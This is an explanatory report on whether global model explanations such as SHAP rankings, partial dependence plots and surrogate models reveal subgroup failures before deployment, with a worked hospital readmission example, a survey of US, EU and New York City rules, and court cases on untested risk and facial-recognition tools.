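# Do global model explanations reveal subgroup failures before deployment?

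## What is a global explanation, and what is a subgroup failure?

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer derives from past cases and applies to new ones. Hospitals use such models to predict which patients will fall ill again, banks to predict which borrowers will default, and welfare offices to choose which claims to check. Many of these models are too complicated for a person to read, so researchers have developed methods that describe in simpler terms how a model turns inputs into outputs. A global explanation summarizes how a model behaves over a whole population of inputs. A subgroup failure occurs when a model performs markedly worse on an identifiable part of that population than on the whole.

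Both ideas are easier to see in a small case. Imagine a hospital that wants to know which patients will be back within 30 days of going home. Its model uses three features (a feature is one input variable): the patient's age, the number of admissions in the past year, and diabetes, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model adds them into a risk score:

score = 0.2 × age + 6 × admissions + 4 × diabetes − 2

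The average patient is 60 years old and had one admission, and a quarter of patients have diabetes, so the average score is 17. Nurses call everyone who scores 25 or more. The model is simple enough that a reader can check each method of explanation against the formula.

### One prediction or the whole model

The model gives an 80-year-old with three admissions and no diabetes a score of 32. A local explanation explains why the model gave that one output. A global method gives age one constant importance score, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) sets out, while a local method gives age a different importance score for each patient.

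The best-known local method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted from a game-theory formula for sharing a payout among players. It belongs to a family of methods called feature attribution, which score how much each feature contributed to an output. A SHAP value divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. The calculation begins with nothing known about the patient, so the best guess is the average score of 17. It then reveals the patient's features one at a time and records how far the expected score moves at each step. Because the order of revealing can matter, it repeats this for every possible order (six, with three features) and takes the average:

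φⱼ(x) = average over all orderings of [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here S is the set of features revealed before feature j, and v(S) is the model's average output when those features hold this patient's values and the others take values from the population. For a model that only adds up weighted features, the order of revealing them makes no difference, and Lundberg and Lee show that each feature contributes its weight times the difference between its value and the average. Age contributes 0.2 × (80 − 60) = 4 points, admissions 6 × (3 − 1) = 12, and the absence of diabetes 4 × (0 − 0.25) = −1. The total is 15, which is the difference between the model's output for this patient, 32, and its average output, 17.

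To get from here to a global explanation, practitioners compute SHAP values for many people, drop the minus signs and average:

importance of feature j = (1/n) × Σᵢ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|

This is the mean absolute SHAP value, which measures how far feature j typically pushes a prediction away from the average, in either direction. Diabetes moves the score by 3 points for the quarter of patients who have it and by 1 point for the rest, which averages to 1.5. If patients' ages are typically 15 years from the mean and their admission counts are typically one admission from the mean, age has a value of 3 and admissions has a value of 6, so a bar chart would put admissions at the top.

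*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues) calls such rankings "makeshift" because local methods were not designed to give a global view. A feature low in the ranking can still matter a great deal for a few people, as *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) found in a model of mortality risk. Even a feature with a score of zero can affect the output. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. This is possible because the SHAP calculation also runs the model on combinations of values that never occur together. The paper recommends shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the values, after which a small average justifies dropping the feature.

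Cohort explanations fall between global and local explanations. They summarise a model over one group of cases at a time. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented medical example in which the features are age and family history, and age is more important overall. But both features matter for young patients with a strong family history, only age matters for young and middle-aged patients with a weak one, and neither matters much for old patients.

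### Curves, imitations and models that people can read

A ranking leaves open whether a feature raises or lowers the score. The partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, fills that gap. It is a curve of the model's average prediction as one feature varies and the others keep their observed values. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, give the estimate in a form equivalent to this:

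PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(v, other features of person i)

The partial dependence at v is the average prediction after setting feature j to v for everyone and leaving the rest of each record unchanged. If the hospital sets every patient's age to 40, the average score is 13; at 80 it is 21. The plot is a straight line that rises 0.2 points per year of age. The same calculation for a single patient gives an individual curve, which is a local explanation, and the partial dependence plot is the average of all patients' curves.

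A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one so that people can read it. If f is the complex model and g the surrogate, the analyst picks the g that minimises

(1/n) × Σᵢ loss( f(xᵢ), g(xᵢ) )

so that g reproduces f's outputs as closely as its simple form allows. The target is the complex model's prediction and not the real outcome, a point that Dandl, Biecek and colleagues, in *Model Interpretation*, stress. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces those outputs. For yes-or-no predictions it can simply be the share of cases on which the two agree.

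Fidelity figures need careful interpretation. Dandl and colleagues fitted a small decision tree, with at most two levels of questions, to a model that sorts loan applicants into good and bad credit risks. The tree agreed with the model on 271 of 330 applicants, or 82 percent, which they considered good enough to interpret the tree. However, the model had rated 284 of the 330 as good, so a surrogate that always predicted "good" would have agreed with it on 86 percent. The tree agreed with the model on 26 of the 46 applicants whom the model rated bad.

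With some models the problem of imitation never arises, because people can read the model itself. *DNAMite* (2024) uses the term glass-box for a model that a collection of simple plots describes completely. Most work on such models concerns additive models, in which each feature has its own curve and the prediction is the sum:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The function g is a fixed conversion, for instance from a probability to a scale on which effects add up. The hospital's score is an additive model with three straight lines. An explainable boosting machine is a more flexible version whose curves can bend and jump to fit the data. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a training procedure that adjusts one feature's curve at a time by a very small step, cycling through the features many times so that their order does not matter. It can also add terms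 for pairs of features. To make a prediction, the computer looks up each feature's value on its curve and adds the results, so the curves are a global explanation with no loss of fidelity. *InterpretML* also compares the method with four standard ones on five datasets. It ranked cases about as well as the best of them, so it loses little accuracy on data of that kind.

### Describing predictions and describing errors

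Partial dependence plots, SHAP summaries, surrogates and the curves of an additive model all describe predictions, and none of their formulas includes what happened to the patients. These explanations would look the same if every patient the hospital's model flagged had stayed healthy.

Permutation importance is different. It is the rise in a model's average error when one feature's values are shuffled, and so it requires outcome data, meaning records of what turned out to be true. Leo Breiman proposed it in 2001 for one type of model, the random forest, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended it to any model:

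importance of feature j = average error with feature j shuffled − average error on the original data

Suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 past patients and knows which of them came back. The model misclassifies 120 of them, an error of 12 percent. An analyst then shuffles the admission counts at random, so that each patient gets someone else's, and the model misclassifies 210, an error of 21 percent. The importance of admissions is the difference, 9 percentage points. Fisher and colleagues prefer the ratio of the two errors, which is 1.75 here. A ratio of 2 means the error doubles without the feature's information, and a ratio of 1 means the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature. In the credit model of Dandl and colleagues, the most important feature was the state of the applicant's bank account, with a ratio of about 1.18.

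When features are correlated, shuffling one of them can produce unrealistic cases, such as a 20-year-old with the medical history of an 80-year-old. The model's error on such a person reveals little about its error on real people. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that the resulting scores can be highly misleading.

Global explanation methods can share a formula and still measure different things. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applies the game-theory formula behind SHAP to the model's error instead of its prediction. The resulting method, SAGE, measures how much accuracy each feature provides, as permutation importance does. But both methods average over everyone in the data, and they attribute error to features rather than to people.

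Official definitions of explainability mostly concern predictions. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on financial regulation, finds no commonly agreed definition and quotes US agencies, which define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". A bank could fully meet that definition even if its model's outputs were wrong.

### Groups on which a model fails

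For a group G, the size of a subgroup failure is a subtraction:

gap(G) = error in G − error overall

Suppose 50 of the hospital's 1,000 past patients are on dialysis. Clerks record some of their routine treatment as admissions, so even stable patients have high admission counts. The model gets 18 of the 50 wrong, an error rate of 36 percent, which is 24 points above the overall rate of 12 percent. With only 50 patients, the estimate is rough. The true error rate for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from the low twenties to almost 50 percent, but even the low end is well above 12 percent. How large a gap counts as "markedly worse" is a judgement that depends on how serious a mistake would be.

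*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the gap as the best group's performance minus the worst group's, which gives one number for a whole division of the population. The gap also depends on which errors the analyst counts. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the model wrongly flags. Of the 1,000 patients, 800 did not come back, and the model flagged 64 of those, a false positive rate of 8 percent. Among the dialysis patients, 40 did not come back, and the model flagged 16 of those, or 40 percent.

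A model can perform worse on a subgroup by one measure and better by another. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. Its false positive rate was about 6 percent over all test images and 11 percent on images of Black patients. But it detected 60 percent of the enlarged hearts in that group, compared with 47 percent overall. Whether this counts as a failure for Black patients depends on whether a false alarm or a missed diagnosis does more harm.

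Whether anyone notices a gap depends first on what information the data include about the group. Some groups are labeled in the data, and evaluators routinely compare them. In the hospital example, patients are labeled by diabetes status. In the X-ray study, they were labeled by age, and the model was right on 91 percent of images from patients up to 60 and 84 percent of images from older patients.

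Other groups are recorded, but nobody has checked the model's errors for them. The hospital's billing files show who is on dialysis, but the model does not use that information and no report breaks down the errors by it. The X-ray data show how much the choice of comparison matters. An evaluator who split the images by sex would have found accuracy of 88 percent for men and 87 percent for women and might have stopped there. The same files also recorded whether the beam entered the chest from the back or the front. The model caught 59 percent of enlarged hearts in images taken from the back and 46 percent in those taken from the front. For products on the market, outsiders often cannot make even basic comparisons. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 19 percent came with information on age subgroups and fewer than 4 percent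 with information on race or ethnicity.

Some groups are never recorded, such as patients who live alone and have no one to notice that they are getting worse. Researchers call the presence of such unlabelled subsets hidden stratification when a model may perform much worse on them. In a 2025 experiment, Bissoto and colleagues added two kinds of mark to X-rays but labelled only one for the evaluation. Comparing images with and without the labelled mark missed a much larger performance gap caused by the unlabelled mark.

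### What an approver has to go on

"Before deployment" means when someone approves the model, using the evidence available then. That evidence is usually held-out data, meaning past cases with known outcomes that the developers kept back from training. For example, the 2026 X-ray study used 80 percent of its images for training, 10 percent for tuning, and the remaining 22,281 for testing. Guidelines for banks call this stage validation and treat it as separate from deployment and later monitoring. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the guidelines also require validators to be independent of the people who built the model.

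Some failures cannot be detected from any such evidence. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on one year of a hospital's surgical records and treated the next three years as its deployment. Soon after the simulated launch, a temporary configuration fault in the records system raised the model's error for a subset of operations. The fault had not yet happened in the first year, so no study of that year's data could have revealed it, and it would be unfair to blame an explanation for missing it. The failure on dialysis patients is different because, on the day of approval, the hospital's files already contain everything needed to calculate it.

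Suppose a model performs much worse on some group, and the person deciding whether to approve it has global explanations and overall performance figures computed from historical data. Will these reveal the failure before the model is deployed?

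## What do regulators and organisations ask to see before a model is used?

The hospital could have calculated its model's error on dialysis patients on the day of approval if someone had asked for it. Whether anyone is required to ask depends on the industry and the country, as the following four sets of rules show.

| Rules | Evidence before use | Can an explanation replace a test? | Results by group? |
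|---|---|---|---|
| US banks: guidance SR 26-2 | A review of the model's design and a comparison of its outputs with real outcomes | It can support the design review, but not replace the comparison with outcomes | No mention |
| US medical devices: FDA draft guidance | A description of the model and a study of its performance on independent data | No, but some software escapes FDA review if clinicians can check its reasoning | Recommended, and compulsory in part for some device types |
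| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Technical documentation and a declared level of accuracy | No | Accuracy for specific groups, in the technical documentation |
| New York City: hiring tools | An independent audit of selection rates | No | Selection rates, but not errors |

### Banks

In April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on how banks check their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, covers statistical models and ordinary machine learning. It excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and AI agents because the regulators consider both too new and fast-changing.

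A bank should normally validate a model before first using it. Validators assess the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense. They also use outcomes analysis to compare the model's outputs with what happened. For a credit model, that could mean checking whether borrowers defaulted about as often as the model predicted.

Explanations are part of the assessment of conceptual soundness. A validator can examine the theory behind some models' design, but for others the regulators suggest that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. They do not define "interpretability measures", but a SHAP ranking or a partial dependence plot would seem to qualify. An explanation can therefore replace a theoretical argument for the model, but not outcomes analysis, which requires outcome data.

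The guidance doesn't mention subgroups, protected groups or fairness. A bank may break down its outcomes analysis by group, but nothing in the guidance prompts it to. The regulators also define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". If a model wrongly rejects good borrowers from a small community, they are denied loans, but the bank loses only a little interest income. A validator focused on financial risk to the bank therefore has little reason to check for that failure.

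The guidance is also weaker than the version it replaced. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the old guidance applied mainly to banks with at least $1 billion in assets, and the new guidance is meant for those with more than $30 billion. The new version drops detailed passages on benchmarking and on staff overriding a model, along with much of the emphasis on independent validators. The regulators now say that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour and not on the bank's organisational structure, but they still want the experts who challenge a model to be independent enough to stay objective.

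One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also announced that the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

### Lending and disparate impact

For decades, a different part of US law gave lenders a reason to compare groups. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lending policy that never refers to race or sex can still be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group and has no legitimate business justification. To manage that risk, a lender has to break down its model's decisions by group.

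Federal regulators dropped the disparate-impact test in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability in all contexts. In July, the OCC told banks in *Fair Lending* (2025) that examiners would no longer request or review the banks' internal disparate-impact analyses. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation followed in August, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FDIC Updates Consumer Compliance Examination Manual to Eliminate Disparate Impact Analysis* (2025), and the credit-union regulator, the NCUA, made a matching change. Examiners still look for disparate treatment, meaning treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic.

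The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further and changed the rule itself. In April 2026 it issued a final rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In May the bureau also cut back the data it collects on small-business lending. It removed the detailed categories for race and ethnicity and no longer requires lenders to report why they denied a loan, so outsiders will find it harder to make the comparison themselves.

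In October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the April rule, according to an announcement from the consumer group representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, and Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises them to keep testing for it. But the state laws face challenges too. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that lenders think New Jersey's rule pushes them towards race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids.

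The CFPB kept the requirement to notify rejected applicants and give them the main reasons, but federal credit rules no longer require lenders to justify gaps between groups. This indirectly makes subgroup failures harder to detect. Disparate-impact analysis compares how often groups get loans, not how often the model is wrong about them, but a lender that has already sorted its applicants by group needs only the repayment records to calculate the errors among those who received loans.

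### Medical devices

US medical regulators have explained why results should be reported by group more clearly than anyone in banking. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when seeking permission to sell devices that use AI. The FDA warns that if a device is evaluated only on the whole population, good performance in some subgroups can hide worse performance in others. A device that performs badly on a group might be unsafe for that group, and the FDA could have to narrow its approved use.

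The FDA asks for both a description of the model and a test of it. The description covers the model's inputs, features, structure and training in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model. The test is a study on independent data, with success criteria that the manufacturer sets in advance. Nothing in the FDA's draft suggests that a good description could make up for a missing test.

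If most of the sick patients in the training data belong to one demographic group, a model may learn to treat membership of that group as a sign of disease. This is a spurious signal, an input pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The FDA notes that such a signal is particularly hard to identify in a complex model whose variables people cannot interpret. It therefore argues that an evaluation is only as good as the quality, diversity and quantity of the test data.

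The draft therefore recommends disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for each named group. The groups are defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and also by disease characteristics, the clinic where staff collected the data, the brand of equipment and, where relevant, the skill of the user. An evaluator who followed this list would have found the difference between X-rays taken from the front and from the back that Bissoto and colleagues reported. The evaluator might still miss the dialysis patients, because the manufacturer would have to think of dialysis as a relevant disease variable. If demographic data are missing, the manufacturer should explain why and how it has controlled the resulting risk. Results for important subgroups should also appear in the labelling, where buyers can read them.

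The draft is less strict about the size of each group. If a manufacturer claims that its device works well for a particular subgroup, the study must include enough of those patients to support the claim statistically. Otherwise, "reasonable numbers" are enough. For example, a device might detect 90 percent of cancers overall but only 16 of the 20 cancers (80 percent) in patients scanned on an older machine. The true rate for the older machine could plausibly be between 56 and 94 percent, so even with the subgroup result, a reviewer could not tell whether the device has a problem with older machines.

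Nearly two years later, the guidance was still a draft. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finishing it as a second-tier priority. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it had moved to the top tier for the following year. Even the final version will contain recommendations, not legal requirements. The FDA's work on generative AI is at an earlier stage. In August, the agency asked in a discussion paper how it should evaluate generative AI devices before and after they reach the market (FDA, 2026).

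Some types of medical device already face binding rules on subgroups. Makers of software that helps radiologists diagnose suspicious lesions must summarise how it performs across relevant categories, such as disease stage and imaging equipment, according to FindLaw's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*. The rule's examples do not include race, sex or age. For another type of imaging software, the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires manufacturers to describe the patient demographics of their training data, which they can do without measuring how well the software works for any of those groups.

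### Software that a clinician can check

An explanation can exempt some medical software from regulatory review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device, so the FDA does not review it. The software may analyse medical information, but not images or signals from instruments. Its recommendations must go to a health professional, not a patient, and the professional must be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations" so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

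The FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. For example, the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules merely because software offers a single recommendation, if only one option makes clinical sense. Developers should still give users a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of its validation. But they do not have to send those results to the FDA, and no official checks whether the results cover any subgroup.

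A reasonable argument for the exemption is that clinicians know things about a patient that are missing from the model's inputs. Suppose the hospital's readmission score qualified, and a nurse saw that a stable dialysis patient scored 35 because of many admissions. The nurse might well recognise the admissions as routine treatment and ignore the score.

That would protect one patient. A nurse reviewing one score at a time would not discover that the model fails on 36 percent of dialysis patients, because that requires collecting many such cases and comparing the scores with patients' outcomes. The method also works only if the error is visible in the inputs. If the clerks had instead left out some patients' admissions, the score would look reassuringly low and the explanation would look sensible. The exemption makes most sense where clinicians have the time and knowledge to disagree with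 the software, and an approver cannot assume they have either.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a general requirement for accuracy by group. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and toys.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't set a number. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must state in the instructions for use what that level is and how it was measured. An overall figure could satisfy this article. Article 13, on transparency, requires that the organisation using the system be able to interpret its output. The instructions must include information that helps explain the output, where applicable, and must cover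 performance on specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate".

Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, has no such qualification. The provider must record the system's overall expected accuracy and its "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom it is to be used. The provider must also describe the tests and the metrics for potentially discriminatory effects. Since the Act lists explanation and accuracy as separate items, a provider cannot offer one in place of the other.

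The Act does not specify which groups to report on, so a provider could report accuracy by sex and age and never look at dialysis patients. The buyer receives the instructions, while the technical documentation is for the authorities. If the provider decides that group results are not "appropriate" for the instructions, a hospital or welfare office may never see them, even though the provider has them. For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, the provider also assesses its own compliance, and no outside body checks the documentation before launch.

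These requirements are not yet binding. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but a change to the law that year postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Organisations can act sooner. Before deciding whether to adopt a proposed welfare model, Amsterdam measured how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups.

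### Hiring tools in New York City

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, makes group results public. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine it within the year before use, and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

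impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. Auditors may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

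The impact ratio does not measure whether the tool selects the right people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 in each group are capable of doing it well. The tool selects 40 men and 40 women, so the impact ratio is 1. But 36 of the selected men are capable, compared with only 22 of the selected women. The tool has therefore rejected 14 of the 50 capable men (28 percent) and 28 of the 50 capable women (56 percent), a difference the published audit would not show.

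Selection rates are a practical measure because an employer knows whether it selected each candidate. It rarely learns how a rejected candidate would have performed, so it cannot calculate the error rates in this example from its own records. Selection rates can show that a tool favours one group, but they cannot establish that it works equally well for every group.

Few employers seem to publish even these figures. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The other employers may still have been complying with the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify.

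Enforcement has been light. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

### What approval documents contain

Medical devices offer the best evidence of what reaches the public record, because the FDA publishes a summary for each device it authorises. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the documents for 692 devices. Only 3.6 percent reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, which matches the figure that Bissoto and colleagues quote. Even those documents may not report performance by group. A summary could state that 12 percent of the patients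 were Black without reporting how well the device performed on them.

A second review, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), looked more directly at performance. Windecker and colleagues examined 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them, or 56 percent. For another 24 percent, the summary stated that there had been no such study. Of the 505 devices with a study, 28.7 percent had results by sex and 23.2 percent had results by age group, or about 16 percent and 13 percent of all 903 devices.

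The public summary is a short extract from a much longer confidential file, and FDA reviewers may have seen subgroup results that the summary omits. Both reviews therefore measure only what manufacturers disclosed. The share that tested subgroups could be higher, but nobody outside the agency can say by how much.

The reply applies less to a hospital deciding whether to buy a device, which is also an approver. The hospital has little beyond the public documents unless it gets more from the manufacturer or runs its own test. For about five in six devices, it could not learn from those documents whether the device works as well for women as for men.

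## How have courts judged models that were not tested on the group concerned?

Regulators often recommend reporting a model's results by group but don't require it, so an organisation can start using a model without knowing how well it works for some of the people it affects. A few of those people have gone to court, but they could rarely prove that the model failed for their group because nobody had tested it on them. Judges had to decide which side the missing evidence should count against.

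### Risk scores in Canadian prisons

Jeffrey Ewert is serving two life sentences in Canada and identifies as Métis, one of the country's Indigenous peoples. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) concerns five tools that the federal prison service used to assess him. One is a psychopathy checklist that the service also used to predict reoffending, and the other four estimate the risk of violent or sexual crimes. Officials considered scores from some of the tools when they set his security level, refused him escorted leave and decided whether to recommend parole.

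Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. One of the tools, the Static-99, adds up points for ten items, such as the offender's age and previous convictions, so anyone with the scoring sheet can see how it calculates a score. But the sheet cannot show whether Indigenous and non-Indigenous people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend.

Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools were probably less valid for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the effect was small and tolerable or severe. Several kinds of analysis can rule out such an effect, but nobody had completed any of them for these tools. A 2013 study suggested that the psychopathy checklist predicted reoffending among Indigenous offenders, but Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified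 that all five tools were valid and free of cultural bias, but the trial judge gave her evidence little weight.

Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. An appeal court had rejected Ewert's claim because he had not shown that the tools gave false results. By seven votes to two, the Supreme Court of Canada decided that he had to show only that the service had failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the tools were accurate. The service had known about the concern since 2000. It had studied some other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners, so it could have studied these five as well.

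The government argued that the tools were valuable because they were objective and reduced bias in clinical judgement. Justice Wagner, writing for the majority, replied that if the tools are useful because scientists can validate them, the service has all the more reason to check that they are accurate. He added that an inaccurate tool might underestimate risk and so endanger the public.

On the same evidence, Ewert lost his claims under the Charter, Canada's constitutional bill of rights. To show that the practice was arbitrary, he had to prove that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the government's aim, but a tool can be less accurate for one group and still predict something. To win on equality, he had to prove that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment, and Hart's evidence showed neither.

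In a narrow remedy, the court declared that the service had broken the law, but it did not cancel any decision about Ewert or order the service to stop using the tools. If the service wanted to keep using them on Indigenous prisoners, it had to study whether and how much the tools' accuracy varied with culture. Depending on the results, it might have to change or abandon them.

Justice Rowe, joined by Justice Côté, dissented on the meaning of "information". He thought it covered facts such as a prisoner's age and criminal record, and that the service only had to record test scores correctly. The law would cover an error such as recording Ewert's score as the 89th percentile when it was the 98th. The next subsection of the same law lets prisoners correct mistakes in their files, where the word clearly refers to facts of this kind.

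Rowe also asked whether the service would have to test the tools separately on Métis people, on women, and on people who live on reserves. This practical objection applies to any demand for subgroup testing, and the majority did not answer it. A tool could work for Indigenous prisoners as a whole but fail for Métis women, and there might be too few Métis women in prison to measure the failure. However, the service had not tested the tools even on Indigenous prisoners as a whole, so the court could decide the case without settling how finely to divide them.

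### Police facial recognition in Wales

South Wales Police used cameras at public events to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. The software, NeoFace Watch, scores how similar two faces are and raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. An officer then compares the two images before anyone approaches the person. In 2017 and 2018 the force may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

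Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, argued that South Wales Police had never properly considered whether its facial recognition software misidentified women and people from ethnic minorities more often. He relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires British public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. A lower court dismissed the argument, partly because it saw no firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

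The first evidence came from Paul Roberts, a manager at the software's maker, who stated that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not give the exact composition, which he called commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that Roberts's statement was not enough to rule out bias, and that someone would have to examine the training data thoroughly. Jain acknowledged that he could not say whether this software was biased.

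Even a full list of the training data would have been indirect evidence, because software trained on equal numbers of men and women can still make more mistakes with one sex. Running the software on faces whose identities are known and counting the errors in each group would be a more direct test. In principle, the force could have commissioned such a test without learning the maker's secrets.

The other evidence was an analysis by a police officer, Dominic Edgell, of 290 alerts from about a year of deployments:

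| Sex | Alerts | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 (34%) | 124 (66%) |
| Women | 102 | 18 (18%) | 84 (82%) |

Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias. Alerts for women were wrong more often than alerts for men, but a number of the false ones involved two people on the watchlist whose facial features were so generic that the software matched them to many others. Of the people correctly matched, 98 percent were "white north European", as were 98.5 percent of those wrongly matched.

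The Court of Appeal found that the question could not be answered from these figures. They give the share of alerts that were wrong, but not the share of innocent passers-by who triggered one, because nobody knew how many men and women had walked past. The same 208 false alerts could therefore mean that the software was worse for men or worse for women. Suppose the cameras scanned 300,000 people. If half were women, the software wrongly flagged 5.6 of every 10,000 women and 8.3 of every 10,000 men. If a third were women, it wrongly flagged 8.4 of every 10,000 women and 6.2 of every 10,000 men.

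The ethnicity figures are even less informative. Only about five of the 290 alerts concerned people who were not white north European, and about three of those were false. That could mean the software rarely misidentified people from ethnic minorities, or that few of them walked past. To protect privacy, the force deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger an alert, so it could not work out how many had walked past or use its own deployments to check for bias.

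The force also pointed out that an officer checked each alert. This did not persuade the judges, because people make mistakes when identifying strangers and the force still had not found out whether the software was biased.

The judges accepted that there was no evidence of bias in this software. But they thought the lower court had "put the cart before the horse" by relying on that lack of evidence, because the duty exists to make public authorities look for such problems. An authority that lacks the relevant information must take reasonable steps to get it, and cannot leave that to a supplier that keeps the details secret. The court declared that the force had breached the duty before and during its use of the system. Bridges also won on two grounds concerning privacy and data protection.

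The equality duty governs how an authority makes a decision, not what it decides. The court required the force to do everything it reasonably could to find out about bias, but did not set a maximum gap in error rates or specify a test. An authority that has considered the issue rigorously can decide how much weight to give it.

### Sentencing in Wisconsin

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court did not require the model to be tested on the group concerned. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales, and the judge sentenced him to six years.

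According to the copy of the opinion published by California Courts (2024), Loomis argued that the secrecy of COMPAS prevented him from challenging its scientific validity, and that it was unfair for the tool to consider gender. Neither Loomis nor the judge knew how COMPAS weighed its inputs. New York had tested the tool on its own offenders, but Wisconsin had not.

The court unanimously allowed judges to keep using the scores. It accepted the use of gender because this made the scores more accurate. But it required officials to attach warnings, including that the method is secret and that nobody had validated the tool in Wisconsin, according to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* in Today's General Counsel. Officials also had to warn judges that some studies had raised questions about whether such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. The ruling cited a recent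 investigation of COMPAS by ProPublica, according to the news organisation's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016).

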